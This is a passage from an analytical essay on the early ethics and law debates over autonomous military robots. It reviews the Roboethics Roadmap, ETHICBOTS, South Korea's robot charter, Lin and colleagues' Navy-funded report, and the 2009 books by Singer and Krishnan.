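The overlap shows that the contributors, like Matthias in 2004, saw a general difficulty with machines that learn. An insurer can pay for the damage when a cleaning robot floods a kitchen, but money does not settle Sparrow's question of who must answer when a robot soldier shoots prisoners.

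The contributors do not name the protection of civilians as a problem. On the page, they distinguish only between humans and robots, not between combatants and civilians. Their remark about the complexity of a hostile scene may cover the danger to civilians, but an engineer could as easily read it as a warning that the robot might get lost or fall over. They mention the people a robot might attack only in the introduction, as populations without the technology.

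#### Recommendations

The Roadmap recommends public debate on "the dynamics and problems facing democracies", a vague phrase. It also advises roboticists on military research programmes to think critically and watch for threats to humankind. This advice suits an ethics for designers, but it does not tell a roboticist which projects to refuse.

Law appears only in the last recommendation, which calls for working groups inside existing organisations to deal with "compliance with international regulations". The Roadmap does not name the organisations or the regulations. Elsewhere it has a long list of treaties and declarations that most nations accept, including European rules on laboratory animals but not the Geneva Conventions. The list also includes the convention that bans biological weapons, so the contributors had an example of a treaty against a whole class of weapon, but they did not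 discuss whether robots might need one.

### ETHICBOTS and the IEEE workshops

ETHICBOTS, a project funded by the European Union, ran in parallel with the Roadmap, and its members presented it at the Genoa workshop. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher in Naples, coordinated it. Its researchers worked from cases, one of which was military robotics. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview with Veruggio and Operto in Dabringer's 2010 volume, describes the project's method. The researchers first examined how predictable and reliable a technology was. They then considered shared values such as human dignity and responsibility, along with European assumptions about technology, and finally compared the results with existing regulations.

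This method suits weapons better than a list does, because it starts from what a particular machine can do. ETHICBOTS also recommended that where a human and a robot share control, the human should have the highest rank that is "compatible with cost-benefit and risk analyses", and that systems that may act without direct supervision should undergo a systematic ethical evaluation.

The condition about costs and benefits seems reasonable for a surgical robot, but it doesn't settle the main dispute about weapons. A commander with jammed radio links could argue that the drawbacks of keeping a human in the loop had come to outweigh the benefits.

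The IEEE committee continued to hold workshops, including the one in Rome where Asaro presented his legal approach to responsibility for robots.

### South Korea's planned charter

In March 2007 the South Korean commerce ministry announced a Robot Ethics Charter, which it expected to finish that year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the charter would cover the limits of robot development, user conduct, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. National Geographic News' *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) reported that the charter would also include ethical standards for engineers to program into robots, a subject the European contributors had left aside.

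Two press reports gave conflicting accounts of the drafters, though neither mentioned a lawyer or a soldier. BBC News (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science-fiction writer, while Reuters described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists.

The ministry had household robots in mind, and military robots would need separate rules. Lexing (2014), a French law firm, recalls that the government predicted every South Korean household would own a robot between 2015 and 2020. By August 2007 the drafters' main aims were to keep humans in control, prevent illegal use, protect the data that robots collect, and make each robot identifiable and traceable. These aims closely resemble the Roadmap's recommendations for humanoids. AFP (2007), which lists them, also quotes a participant named Kim, who said the purpose was "not to restrict the development of robotics".

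South Korea therefore excluded robots like Samsung's sentry gun, which had alarmed foreign journalists only months earlier. Promising separate rules for them is sensible if somebody writes those rules, because a household code is no use for governing an armed guard on a border. A 2008 law on intelligent robots allowed the government to proclaim the charter, but the government appears never to have adopted a final text. In the 2010 interview, Veruggio and Operto still described South Korea and Japan as having only started to draw up guidelines.

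### How much a list of problems can settle

Veruggio had expected the charter to take a long time. In an article for The Engineer, a British magazine, he wrote that a charter should contain answers, while roboethics was still "identifying the real questions". The Roadmap should therefore be judged by the questions it identified. Within one page it noted liability, unpredictable learning and the claim that robots might behave better than soldiers, all before Sparrow and Arkin published their main texts on these subjects.

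The roadmap's list of questions omitted civilians, the proportionality of attacks and the risk of making war easier. This is probably partly because the participants were chosen for their interest in technology and culture, which shaped the problems they noticed. A military lawyer would almost certainly have raised the Geneva Conventions.

The format has another weakness that more experts would not have fixed. The page lists the stress of wearing an exoskeleton beside liability for war crimes without indicating which matters more, and it does not show how many of the 50 contributors agreed with each entry. Some entries are also hard to reconcile. The listed problems include robots being unable to manage a hostile scene, while the benefits include robots potentially behaving more ethically than soldiers, which is unlikely in a scene they cannot manage. People who disagree can all accept such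 a list because they do not have to choose between its entries. The word "potentially" also makes the claim about ethics almost impossible to disprove.

In the 2010 interview, Veruggio said the most important problem was whether robots should be allowed to kill. He argued that only beings with reason and free will can bear moral responsibility, so only humans may decide whether other humans live or die. He considered giving robots a "license to kill" too grave a decision for any nation to make alone. He also raised points missing from the Roadmap's military page, including that robots could not reliably tell bystanders from enemies and that hackers might turn them against their owners.

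Veruggio's argument, unlike an entry in a list, is open to objection. On Sparrow's landmine model, people remain responsible for a weapon that merely reacts, so the machine's lack of free will does not by itself show that it may never fire. Veruggio would also have to show that a person who sets such a weapon in advance has not made the decision to kill.

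## The US Navy-funded report of 2008

*Autonomous Military Robotics*, by Lin and colleagues, argues about most of the problems that the European Roadmap listed and left for others to debate. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the study, which is dated 20 December 2008. Lin and colleagues' research group at California Polytechnic State University released it the following February. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), lists the consultants as Asaro, Colin Allen of Indiana University and Wendell Wallach of Yale. Much of the chapter on programming came from Allen and Wallach's book *Moral Machines* (2008).

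Lin and colleagues saw ethics partly as a way to keep research going, and they wanted to guide the work rather than encumber it. They cited genetically modified food, where they thought neglect of public worries had led to a backlash that stalled progress. In *Robots in War*, a shorter version of the report for an academic volume, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) wrote that they did not mean to "limit" research.

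Lin and colleagues begin with a "presumptive case" for robots, one that stands unless someone gives good enough reasons against it. Robots could search caves, patrol streets full of snipers and clear bombs. They would not tire or lose morale, and each could do the work of many soldiers. Like Arkin, Lin and colleagues also expected them to commit fewer atrocities than soldiers. Since a remotely operated robot can also search a cave or clear a bomb, the case for letting the machine decide depends largely on speed. Lin and colleagues also show how speed can be dangerous. In the North American blackout of 2003, they write, a single fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns that left operators practically no time to step in.

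### What counted as a robot

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. The thinking must be "deliberative" and "non-mechanical", so they exclude land mines. They also exclude remote-controlled toy cars, because the user makes every decision, but they count the Predator drone as a robot because it steers itself.

The report does not specify how much processing amounts to thinking. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine falls between a land mine and the Phalanx, which the report counts as a robot. CAPTOR lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them.

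The report defines autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without outside control, "at least in some areas of operation". By this definition, a Predator is autonomous in navigation and a Phalanx is autonomous in firing. The definition is accurate, but it makes "autonomous robot" ambiguous, since the phrase covers both abilities and few people object to an aircraft that flies itself to a map reference. The report also sets aside the kind of autonomy that philosophers connect with free will and moral responsibility, yet its answer to Sparrow depends on that kind.

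### A robot with a soldier's virtues

A robot has what Lin and colleagues call operational morality if its designers have foreseen every situation it will meet and programmed a suitable response. It has functional morality if it can assess moral considerations itself. They thought robots would increasingly need functional morality, because the machines would meet conditions nobody had anticipated and become too complex for engineers to predict.

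A programmer can try to give a robot ethics from the top down, by choosing a moral theory and turning it into rules. The report considered Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, but objected that it disregards consequences. The principle also fits badly with a robot that simply obeys orders, because every question about the robot's ethics becomes a question about its commander's. The report then considered utilitarianism, which requires the action with the best overall results. No computer can work out all the results of an action, especially in the time available during a battle. The theory might also approve of executing an innocent man to prevent a riot.

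In a bottom-up approach, engineers let the machine learn how to behave. They might reward good behaviour, or breed successive generations of programs and keep the best ones. But they need a way to measure good behaviour before they can reward it, and finding one is much of the problem. A trained network also provides no explanation for its actions.

Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid approach based on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that asks what kind of character a person should have. Virtues depend on a person's role, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. People acquire virtues through practice, which resembles machine learning, but a list of virtues can also serve as a standard for judging what the machine has learned. The ideal military robot would be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies, and able to tell them apart. Lin and colleagues thought this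 approach would appeal to officers, who already try to build character in their soldiers and would value a machine with stable habits.

The general idea has proved workable, since companies now train language models on both written principles and feedback. But whoever trains a robot in virtue ethics must still decide which attacks were brave and which were reckless, and "courage" is no easier to put into code than "civilian". The authors admitted that a virtuous robot was a long way off. For the foreseeable future, they recommended giving robots a "virtuous partial character" and keeping them out of situations that this character could not handle. That requires someone to identify those situations in advance, but the authors had said that designers would increasingly lack such foresight.

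### The laws of war as a stand-in

Lin and colleagues proposed that, until engineers could build such a character, they program the laws of war and the rules of engagement into robots "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality". The rules were already written, and the American military accepted them. Programmers would not have to choose between Kant and the utilitarians or decide whether morality differs between cultures. A robot with one narrow task would need only a few of the rules.

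Using the law as a stand-in for morality largely settles whose morality the robot should follow. It also provides a public standard, so a lawyer can say that a robot broke the law without knowing anything about its software.

Using the laws of war as a temporary stand-in for general moral principles does not settle how a robot should act in a case that nobody foresaw. Lin and colleagues had rejected purely top-down programming because a robot that follows fixed rules can "do horrible things" when events surprise its programmers. The laws of war are also a set of rules, and soldiers need judgement to apply them, which the robot lacks. Lin and colleagues recognised much of this. They wrote that the correct reading of the law in a particular situation is often open to dispute, and that resolving conflicts between duties requires the more general moral principles that the stand-in was meant to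 replace.

The lack of numerical limits is another difficulty. The rules of engagement require troops to minimise harm to civilians. Lin and colleagues ask whether this forbids an attack that would probably kill more civilians than combatants, or one that would kill half as many civilians as combatants. They also ask whether an army may kill five civilians to reach one high-ranking enemy. Nobody has set such limits, so a programmer would have to make them up, as Arkin's group did.

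Their treatment of unlawful orders is also inconsistent. They say that a robot programmed never to break the laws of war would refuse an unlawful order, "unlike human soldiers who are trained to unfailingly follow all orders". This is wrong about soldiers, because American troops have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and a court martial rejected Lieutenant William Calley's defense that he had followed orders at My Lai. Later they write that a properly programmed robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally". Both statements about robots can be true if the programmer ranks the law above the commander, but then the robot will also refuse lawful orders that it mistakes for unlawful ones.

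### Robots as products and quasi-agents

The legal chapter starts with the law on faulty products. If a toy robot fires plastic missiles and children choke on them, the parents can sue the manufacturer. They would normally have to show that the manufacturer was negligent, either by failing to warn of a danger it knew about or by failing to take proper care. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice. Lin and colleagues point out that robot makers had no settled industry standards and urge them to develop some.

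Courts can also divide the blame. If a robot hits someone because of a poor recognition program, a bad camera and a weak battery, a court might hold one supplier 90 per cent responsible and another 10 per cent. This is a useful reply to the claim that nobody is at fault for a harm with many causes.

Product liability law helps victims much less in war. American law bars most claims against the government for damage done in combat, and a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects many contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications. The family of a farmer shot by a robot in Iraq would probably not get the hearing that the parents of the child who choked could get.

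For more sophisticated robots, Lin and colleagues suggest the status of "quasi-agent", something with part of a person's legal standing. Their main example is children, who have legal protection but cannot sign contracts, and whom courts usually shield from punishment. Lin and colleagues also describe the law of agency, under which a person is bound by a contract that his agent signs for him. By analogy, whoever permits a robot to act on his behalf would be responsible for what it does. They suggest making this explicit in a statute that neither burdens owners so heavily that nobody buys robots nor lets manufacturers escape liability for bad designs.

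If the law treats a robot like a child, it excuses the robot and the court still has to find an adult to blame, whereas if it treats the robot like an agent, the person who sent it is responsible. The agency rule would work just as well if the law treated the robot as equipment, so calling it a quasi-person adds little. The authors also warn that the label could create pressure to turn robots into full persons.

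Like Sparrow, they doubt that anyone could punish a robot. They recall an English Lord Chancellor's remark that corporations have "no soul to damn and no body to kick". A court can at least fine a corporation, because corporations exist to make money. A robot has a body, but kicking it would not reform it or deter other robots. Destroying a dangerous robot would be a precaution rather than a punishment, like putting down a dangerous dog.

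### Who accepts the risk

In the chapter on risk, Lin and colleagues reply to Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They say that armies would give robots a "slave morality", a phrase they use differently from Nietzsche, meaning that a robot may choose its methods but never its goals. They argue that such a robot is a tool, and that commanders are responsible for the tools they choose. Blame would pass to a programmer or manufacturer only for deliberate misprogramming or a fault that the commander did not know about. They think nobody should build a machine that can choose its own goals.

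Sparrow could accept most of this. He had said that people remain responsible for a weapon that works like a landmine, so the reply shows that armies can avoid his problem by not building the machine he described. The reply works less well against Matthias, who was concerned about machines that learn. Lin and colleagues say that learning would improve the robot's methods while the laws of war stayed fixed in its program. But a robot on patrol might learn that men carrying shovels at night often plant bombs. Its rule against attacking civilians would then protect fewer people, even though the wording had not changed and no commander had decided to narrow it.

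The report then lists five factors for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, taken from Joseph DesJardins's textbook *An Introduction to Business Ethics* (2003).

| Factor | What it concerns | Their conclusion about military robots |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Whether people accept the risk voluntarily | Only the military command consents, so it is responsible |
| Informed consent | Whether they know what they are accepting | Enemy soldiers and civilians have no right to know |
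| Affected population | Who is in danger | Robots must endanger civilians no more than soldiers do |
| Seriousness | How bad the harm would be | Killing enemy soldiers is acceptable in war, but torture is not |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Only extensive testing can establish this |

Informed consent makes sense for a worker who can leave a dangerous job or a customer who can buy something else, but civilians in a war zone have no such choice. Lin and colleagues conclude that the morality of deploying robots does not depend on it. They even suggest that telling enemy civilians about the danger might look like terrorism. This argument overlooks the duty to warn. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already required a commander to do all he could to warn the authorities before a bombardment, except in an assault. An army can tell residents that armed robots will patrol a district after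 dark without revealing how the robots work.

Without consent, the test is a comparison of harm. The report would accept deployment as soon as testing showed that robots' mistakes were "on average, no worse than" those of the typical soldier. A robot could meet this standard by doing much better than soldiers in open country and much worse in a market. The number of encounters matters too. If soldiers and robots both wrongly shoot one civilian in every 1,000 encounters, but robots are cheap enough for an army to run ten times as many patrols, the robots will wrongly shoot ten times as many civilians. The report counts each robot's ability to do the work of many soldiers as a benefit, but its risk test does not account for the additional encounters.

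### The robot outside the safe house

In one scenario that tests the framework well, a ground robot watches a suspected insurgent safe house. It combines sound, images, ground vibration and temperature to estimate how many people are inside, then uses reports from unmanned aircraft to estimate how many are combatants. Lin and colleagues stress that the result can only be a probability. In another version, an officer orders an attack, but the robot detects many children through the walls and refuses.

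The people inside have not consented to the risk. The officer has, but under the report's account of informed consent, he should know how often the robot's estimates are wrong. The people at risk include children, and the harm is death. The remaining factor is the probability of that harm.

Suppose the robot counts eight people, all of whom a missile would kill. It calculates a 70 per cent chance that this is an insurgent meeting, with six fighters and two civilians, and a 30 per cent chance that it is a family.

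- Expected combatant deaths: 0.7 × 6 = 4.2
- Expected civilian deaths: (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 8) = 3.8

If the rule is that expected civilian deaths must not exceed expected combatant deaths, the robot may fire. If the limit is half of expected combatant deaths, or 2.1, the robot must refuse. The looser rule allows an attack once the chance of a meeting reaches 67 per cent, and the stricter one only at 89 per cent. Lin and colleagues mention both possible rules and choose neither, so their framework does not determine whether the robot may fire. Under the looser rule, the robot would fire despite a 30 per cent chance of killing a whole family and no fighters.

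The robot's estimates may also be poor. Heat cameras cannot see through an ordinary wall, and radar that can detect someone behind one may reveal little about the person's age.

The report leaves open whether the robot or the officer should prevail. Usually the refusal should stand until somebody has checked, because an army can attack an hour later but cannot undo a missile strike. The exception is when insurgents are about to fire on troops from the house and a delay could get people killed. The comparison with the typical soldier also leaves out other choices. A robot does not need to protect itself, so the officer could send it through the door to look, which would be far more dangerous for a soldier.

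### The list of issues and the first-generation problem

Lin and colleagues collect 24 issues in six groups.

| Group | Issues |
|---|---|
| Legal | Unclear responsibility; refusing orders; soldiers' consent to working with risky machines |
| Just war | Who decides to attack; lower barriers to war; vague laws and rules of engagement |
| Technical | Telling targets from civilians; first-generation errors; robots running amok; unauthorised overrides; competing moral theories; coordinated attacks |
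| Human and robot | Trust within a squad; self-defence; winning over local people; "comfort" (sex) robots for troops |
| Society | More desperate enemy tactics; proliferation; a space race; dependence on technology; policing and privacy |
| Other | Military use of ethicists as cover; robot rights; halting research as a precaution |

The list is broader than the Roadmap's single page and gives an argument with most entries. The report describes a conflict over self-defence with Arkin, who wanted robots to hold their fire because they need not protect themselves. A robot may cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and an enemy who captures one intact could copy it or turn it against its owners. The report suggests a compromise, but any compromise that lets the robot shoot to save itself removes the best reason for expecting it to behave better than a soldier. An army could instead have a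 captured robot erase its own software, which would harm nobody.

They also question the "eyes on target" requirement. They suggest that a thoroughly tested recognition program could stand in for human eyes, and that the laws of war might even require its use once it outperformed a remote operator. Their reasoning is sound if the requirement exists only to prevent mistakes. Veruggio would object that it also ensures a human being decides who dies, however accurate the machine is.

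The report's most useful idea is the first-generation problem. Nobody can know what mistakes a new kind of robot will make until it has made them, and an armed robot's first mistakes may be fatal. Lin and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because it would be wrong to deploy robots before knowing the risk to civilians, but it may not be possible to measure that risk until the first deaths have occurred.

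The report proposes long and realistic testing, first in "artificial and human-free environments" and only at the end near civilians. It acknowledges that the battlefield will differ from the test site and that nobody can run millions of lines of code through every possible use. A simpler problem is that a test without people cannot show how the robot treats people. It can show that the gun turns when it should and that the robot does not drive into a ditch, but not whether the robot can recognise a civilian such as a farmer.

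The report also suggests using the first robots only in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably left. This would limit the harm if civilians had in fact left, but many stayed in Fallujah in November 2004 despite warnings. Kill boxes would also be a poor place to train robots to tell combatants from civilians, because a robot that shot everyone would look very accurate where almost everyone is a combatant.

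### The recommendations and the Navy's money

Lin and colleagues recommend aiming for robots that behave at least as ethically as soldiers, testing them rigorously and not hurrying them into service. They want more work on the hybrid design, on the meaning of a "warrior code of ethics" and on the chain of responsibility, and more openness about military programmes where security allows. They consider distinguishing combatants from civilians one of the most urgent problems. Until someone solves it, armies could confine lethal robots to kill boxes, let them attack only weapons and machines, deny them self-defence or give them non-lethal weapons first.

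These precautions are sensible, but the report sets no figures or deadlines for them. It does not specify how many errors would be too many, or who outside the armed forces should see the test results. It does say that deploying robots that failed in testing might be immoral.

Lin, Bekey and Abney considered halting research as a precaution but rejected the idea, mainly because few of the problems seemed imminent. That reason also supports a pause, since delaying a weapon that is years away does little harm now. Their better argument was that other countries would continue their research, so a country that banned it alone would only put itself at a disadvantage. This is a reason to seek a treaty, and they expected that controlling proliferation would probably require new treaties.

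The Navy's funding had clear advantages. It paid engineers and philosophers to work together on questions soldiers would face, such as what happens when a robot refuses an order, and it did not stop them from publishing critics' objections. In the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's press release, Lin praised the Office of Naval Research for its "foresight."

The funding also seems to have set the study's point of view. "We" usually means the United States. The authors set aside the question of moral relativism partly because American robots would follow the American military's code anyway. That is reasonable for a programmer but would not reassure the people facing the robots. The twelve people they thank by name worked at institutions in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Korea, and none in Iraq or Afghanistan, where American forces were using most of the machines. The study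 ends by warning that "irrational public fears" or accidents could derail research and national security interests.

Sharkey had worried that armed forces would point to ethicists as a reason to go ahead and then ignore the risks. Lin and colleagues answer that this would be easy to spot, because defence organisations would fund little ethics research or disregard experts' advice, though they concede that people might notice too late. But low funding is an unreliable sign, since an army that wanted ethicists as cover would also have to pay for them. Checking whether an army follows the advice is more useful, but Lin and colleagues mostly advised testing, study and caution, so an army could follow nearly all of their advice and still deploy the weapon that Sharkey opposed.

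### Reception

*The Times* of London reported on the study in February 2009 under a headline saying that killer robots must learn a "warrior code". The headline obscured that this code was a long-term hope and that the study's immediate advice was to program robots to follow the law. The university's repository records 24,336 downloads of the study by Lin and colleagues. The figure is undated but high for a technical report in philosophy, though downloads do not show whether readers agreed. The same page lists only two news mentions, which is certainly an incomplete count. The three authors later edited *Robot Ethics*, an MIT Press collection with chapters by Sharkey and Asaro.

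## The books of 2009: Singer's Wired for War and Krishnan's Killer Robots

Lin and colleagues wrote for the Navy and other specialists, but in 2009 two books took the subject to a wider audience. Peter W. Singer based *Wired for War* (2009) on interviews and wrote it for general readers. Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots: Legality and Ethicality of Autonomous Weapons* (2009) is an academic survey of the technology, law and ethics. Krishnan told Dabringer that he had been interested in private armies but looked for another topic when he found that Singer had already written a book about them.

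### Whether robots are a revolution

A "revolution in military affairs" is a change that makes an older way of fighting obsolete. The American analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued in 1994 that new technology produces one only if armies also change their tactics and organisation. In 1940, for example, France had plenty of tanks, but Germany had grouped its tanks into special divisions and coordinated them by radio. In the 1990s many Pentagon planners expected precise weapons and computer networks to bring the next revolution.

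Singer thinks robots are a bigger change than any of these. He argues that the machine gun and the atomic bomb changed how people fought, but robots change who does the fighting, and so end a human monopoly that has lasted 5,000 years. This claim went further than his evidence. A person in Nevada fired the Predator's missiles, so the drone had changed where the warrior sat, and only an autonomous weapon would replace him. It was also too early to speak of a revolution by Krepinevich's standard, because the ground robots in Iraq mostly helped existing bomb-disposal units do the same job as before.

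Singer calls robotics the most important weapons development since the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but governments took up the ethical questions only after Hiroshima, and arms control has lagged behind ever since. Singer fears the same delay with robots because they too sound like science fiction.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is much less helpful for deciding how to control robots because, as Singer himself points out, a bomb requires a huge industrial complex, while a hobbyist can build something like the Army's hand-thrown Raven drone for about $1,000. Inspectors who can watch a few uranium plants cannot watch everyone who buys a small motor and a camera.

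Krishnan was more cautious. He told Dabringer that he had doubted the supposed revolution because its weapons did so little against guerrillas. He came to think this hardly mattered, because armies adopt attractive technology first and find a use for it later. Armed sentry robots were already guarding closed-off areas. If they did well there, he expected armies and police forces to want them for attacks or for use inside cities, which he would count as a major revolution. His claim is easier to test than Singer's because he named the event that would confirm it.

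### What Singer's interviews show

Singer interviewed robot scientists, science-fiction writers, 19-year-old drone pilots, four-star generals, Iraqi insurgents, journalists in Pakistan and Lebanon, and staff of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. He said no foundation wanted to fund a book on robots and war.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what people believe. A senior official in the Bush administration told Singer that unmanned warfare played to America's strength because its technology scares people. A Lebanese newspaper editor, speaking while a drone flew overhead, told him that it made Americans and Israelis look like cowards who were afraid to fight. Two interviews cannot establish how common either view was, but the editor's answer shows that the official could not assume the enemy would be afraid.

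Interviews can give good reason to study a problem, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. One Predator pilot described shooting at people for 12 hours, driving home and asking his child about homework 20 minutes later. In a talk in February 2009 Singer said that such pilots had higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than many units in Iraq. Six months later he told Dabringer, more cautiously, that many of them suffered combat stress equal to, and sometimes greater than, that of some units there. The introduction to the volume containing that interview mentions Air Force reports that the effect might be much smaller. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who worked for the US military's health surveillance centre, compared the medical records of drone pilots with those of other Air Force pilots. After adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments, they found similar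 rates of mental health problems in the two groups.

Singer's figures need similar care. He said in the talk that American forces had gone into Iraq with a handful of drones and no ground robots, and now had 5,300 drones and 12,000 ground robots. In the interview he gave a higher figure for an earlier date, more than 7,000 drones at the end of 2008. Growth was fast by either count, but most of these machines were unarmed. Krishnan put the number of Predators at almost 200, under 3 per cent of 7,000. On the ground, the Army had sent three armed SWORDS robots to Iraq. The totals show how quickly the forces adopted robots for surveillance and bomb disposal, but they are poor evidence about armed robots and no evidence about robots that choose their own targets.

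### The loop and the public

Singer compared armed autonomous robots to the Harry Potter villain whom nobody dares to name, because officials would not discuss them. Officials said they would never happen, yet he had found four Pentagon research projects on aspects of them. Wired for War also cites a US Joint Forces Command study titled "Taking the Human Out of the Loop". Thomas Adams, a retired Army colonel cited in the book, thought that the human in the loop was becoming a supervisor who steps in only when the system fails, though the crew of the Vincennes had shown that a supervisor may not step in even then.

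His interviews also showed a movement in the opposite direction. One four-star general spent two hours watching Predator video of a single compound, decided to attack it and chose the size of the bomb, which is normally a captain's job. The general said he was taking personal responsibility and that nobody knew the commander's intent better than the commander. The Secretary of the Air Force worried that politicians would want to do the same. This is close to an ideal case for Sparrow, since a named person made the decision and accepted the blame. But at two hours a target, a general could judge only six in a 12-hour day. Such close control becomes impossible as the number of robots grows, which is when armies would most like to hand decisions to software.

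Singer shared Asaro's worry that robots would make it easier to go to war, and he argued that video from the machines could let the public see more of war while experiencing less of it. The United States had already stopped drafting soldiers, declaring war and raising taxes to pay for it, so replacing soldiers with machines would leave even fewer families with someone at risk. Meanwhile, thousands of clips from the machines' cameras were appearing on the internet. Someone sent Singer a film of a Predator strike that threw bodies into the air, set to a cheerful pop song about wanting to fly. Soldiers called such clips "war porn". Singer compared them to the highlights of a basketball game, which leave out the strategy and the training.

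That is plausible for clips that soldiers choose and share, but footage can also make people angry about a war. In April 2010 WikiLeaks published video from an American helicopter whose crew had killed two Reuters employees in Baghdad, which caused outrage in many countries. The effect of a clip probably depends a good deal on who selects it and why.

### The legal questions that Singer asked

Singer's chapter on law consists largely of questions. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at George Mason University, lists several in his review for American Scientist (2009): whether a Predator pilot in Nevada is a combatant whom the enemy may attack, whether a robot that cannot intend anything can commit a war crime, and whether its manufacturer or programmer is guilty if a bug kills civilians.

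Some of these questions were less open than they seemed. A member of the armed forces who flies combat missions remotely is a combatant, and so is a lawful target even on the drive home. The legal status of a CIA employee who does the same work is much less clear. The question about the software bug was harder because a programmer who makes an honest mistake lacks the guilty mind that crimes normally require.

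Singer's interviews are more valuable as a record of how unprepared the institutions were. At Human Rights Watch, two staff members argued in front of him about which rules applied, and brought up the Prime Directive, a rule from *Star Trek*. The Red Cross told him that too much else was going wrong in the world to spend time on robots. A scientist working for the Pentagon saw no ethical problem unless a machine repeatedly killed the wrong people, which he called "just a product recall issue".

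Singer gave Dabringer an example of why waiting is dangerous. In July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle published a story in which submarines blockade Britain by attacking civilian ships. According to Singer, the British navy mocked the idea, because no nation would commit such a crime and any officer who did would be shot by his own side. Germany declared a submarine blockade the following February. A law against using a weapon in some way is therefore weak evidence that nobody will do it. That doesn't make the law useless, since Singer adds that the dispute over the legality of Germany's attacks helped bring the United States into the war.

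### Krishnan on autonomy and existing law

The technical part of Krishnan's book traces automated weapons back to mines, torpedoes and the German weapons of the Second World War. He explained to Dabringer why the Predator succeeded where Goliath, a small German tracked vehicle packed with explosives, had failed. Goliath's operator had to stay close to it, and the enemy could stop it by cutting its link to the operator. Satellite links and television pictures let the Predator's operator work from far away. Krishnan regarded the Predator as a military success but only a modest technical advance, and thought the really big step would be a weapon that makes intelligent decisions without an operator.

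In the interview he described autonomous weapons as those that "select and attack targets by themselves". He gave a fuller account four years after the book, in E-International Relations' *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, where he treats autonomy as a spectrum with three kinds of weapon on it:

- Some weapons attack a unique target that a person has chosen. The cruise missile is the oldest example.
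- Some follow fixed rules about what to attack, where and when. Such a machine can be made to obey the laws of war, but an enemy who works out its rules can defeat it.
- Some learn for themselves. Krishnan calls this true autonomy and thinks that people would find it very hard to keep control of such machines.

Arkin's robot belongs in the rule-following category and Matthias's rover in the learning one. The first category is loosely defined. Krishnan includes in it a tiny drone that searches for one individual by facial recognition and kills him without harming anyone else. A person chooses the target, but the drone decides who matches, a decision that a missile flying to fixed coordinates does not make. If the drone scanned a city of a million people and wrongly matched one face in 100,000, it would still pick out about ten innocent people.

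Krishnan was much more definite about the law than Singer. He argued that no rule bans autonomous weapons as such, and that a weapon would be unlawful in itself only if it were "completely and inherently incapable" of complying. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could still satisfy the requirements of discrimination and proportionality in a place without civilians. He thought it absurd to demand perfect accuracy when bad human decisions and legal weapons had killed so many civilians in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also rejected the analyst David Isenberg's view that customary law already requires a human in the loop, since navies had long used mines that trigger themselves.

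Krishnan's reasoning about particular uses is sound, but one of his supporting points is weak. He said that more than 40 states were developing autonomous weapons, and took this as a sign that they expected to resolve the legal problems. Singer had given a similar figure, 43 countries besides the United States, for work on military robots of any kind. If both used the same count, it includes countries that wanted only a small reconnaissance aircraft.

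Krishnan would divide legal responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer. The manufacturer would have to specify the weapon's exact limits, and the armed forces would write regulations on its use. After an accident, investigators could ask whether the weapon had worked as the manufacturer guaranteed and whether the commander had kept to the regulations. A government that deployed a weapon too unpredictable for such a guarantee would be grossly negligent. This is a practical answer to Sparrow, and it works better than having someone type their name before a mission because it gives a court something to check.

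### His arguments on both sides

Krishnan wrote *Killer Robots* to decide whether war without risk to one's own side would be a more humane way to fight or the "ultimate perversion" of war. He told Dabringer that he had not found the answer.

His case for robots was that weapons with better judgement than soldiers could spare civilians, and that failure would matter less for robots armed with non-lethal weapons because nobody's life would depend on them. His objections began with the discomfort people would feel about a one-sided massacre, even if every victim were a lawful target. He also argued that soldiers would become "managers of violence" and lose their reluctance to kill, so more people might die. He wanted nuclear bombers to keep their crews for this reason. He feared war by assassination as well. He put the number of people killed by the CIA's Phoenix Program in South Vietnam at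 20,000, and thought tiny robots could make such a campaign easier to carry out and harder to detect.

Krishnan's objection about unfairness would count equally against artillery, and he half admits the problem when he notes that the laws of war do not require a fair fight. His argument about reluctance to kill is better, but it has the awkward consequence that an army following his advice would have to accept some harm to its own people to maintain that reluctance. He says that operators of remotely controlled weapons suffer from stress, which might tempt armies to leave targeting to a machine. But the same stress shows that the operators still find killing difficult, which is what he wants to preserve.

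### The rules that Krishnan proposed

Krishnan doubted that anyone could outlaw autonomous weapons completely, because their promise was too great for capable nations to ignore. He proposed a set of narrower limits instead:

| Proposal | His reason | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a legal definition and permitted roles | A treaty without one cannot be enforced | A broad definition catches cruise missiles that states already own, and a narrow one is easy to evade |
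| Allow autonomous weapons only in defensive roles, such as guarding closed-off areas | Few civilians are there | Owners can move a guard robot somewhere else |
| Cap the numbers of offensive unmanned systems, whether or not they are autonomous | Inspectors can count machines | Small drones are cheap and easy to hide |
| Negotiate separate treaties for aircraft, ground vehicles and so on | This avoids one broad definition | Armed forces have different priorities, so talks would be slow |
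| Set up a control regime for exports of military robots | Dictators could use them on their own people | Russia, China, Iran and Ukraine had already spread cruise missile technology |
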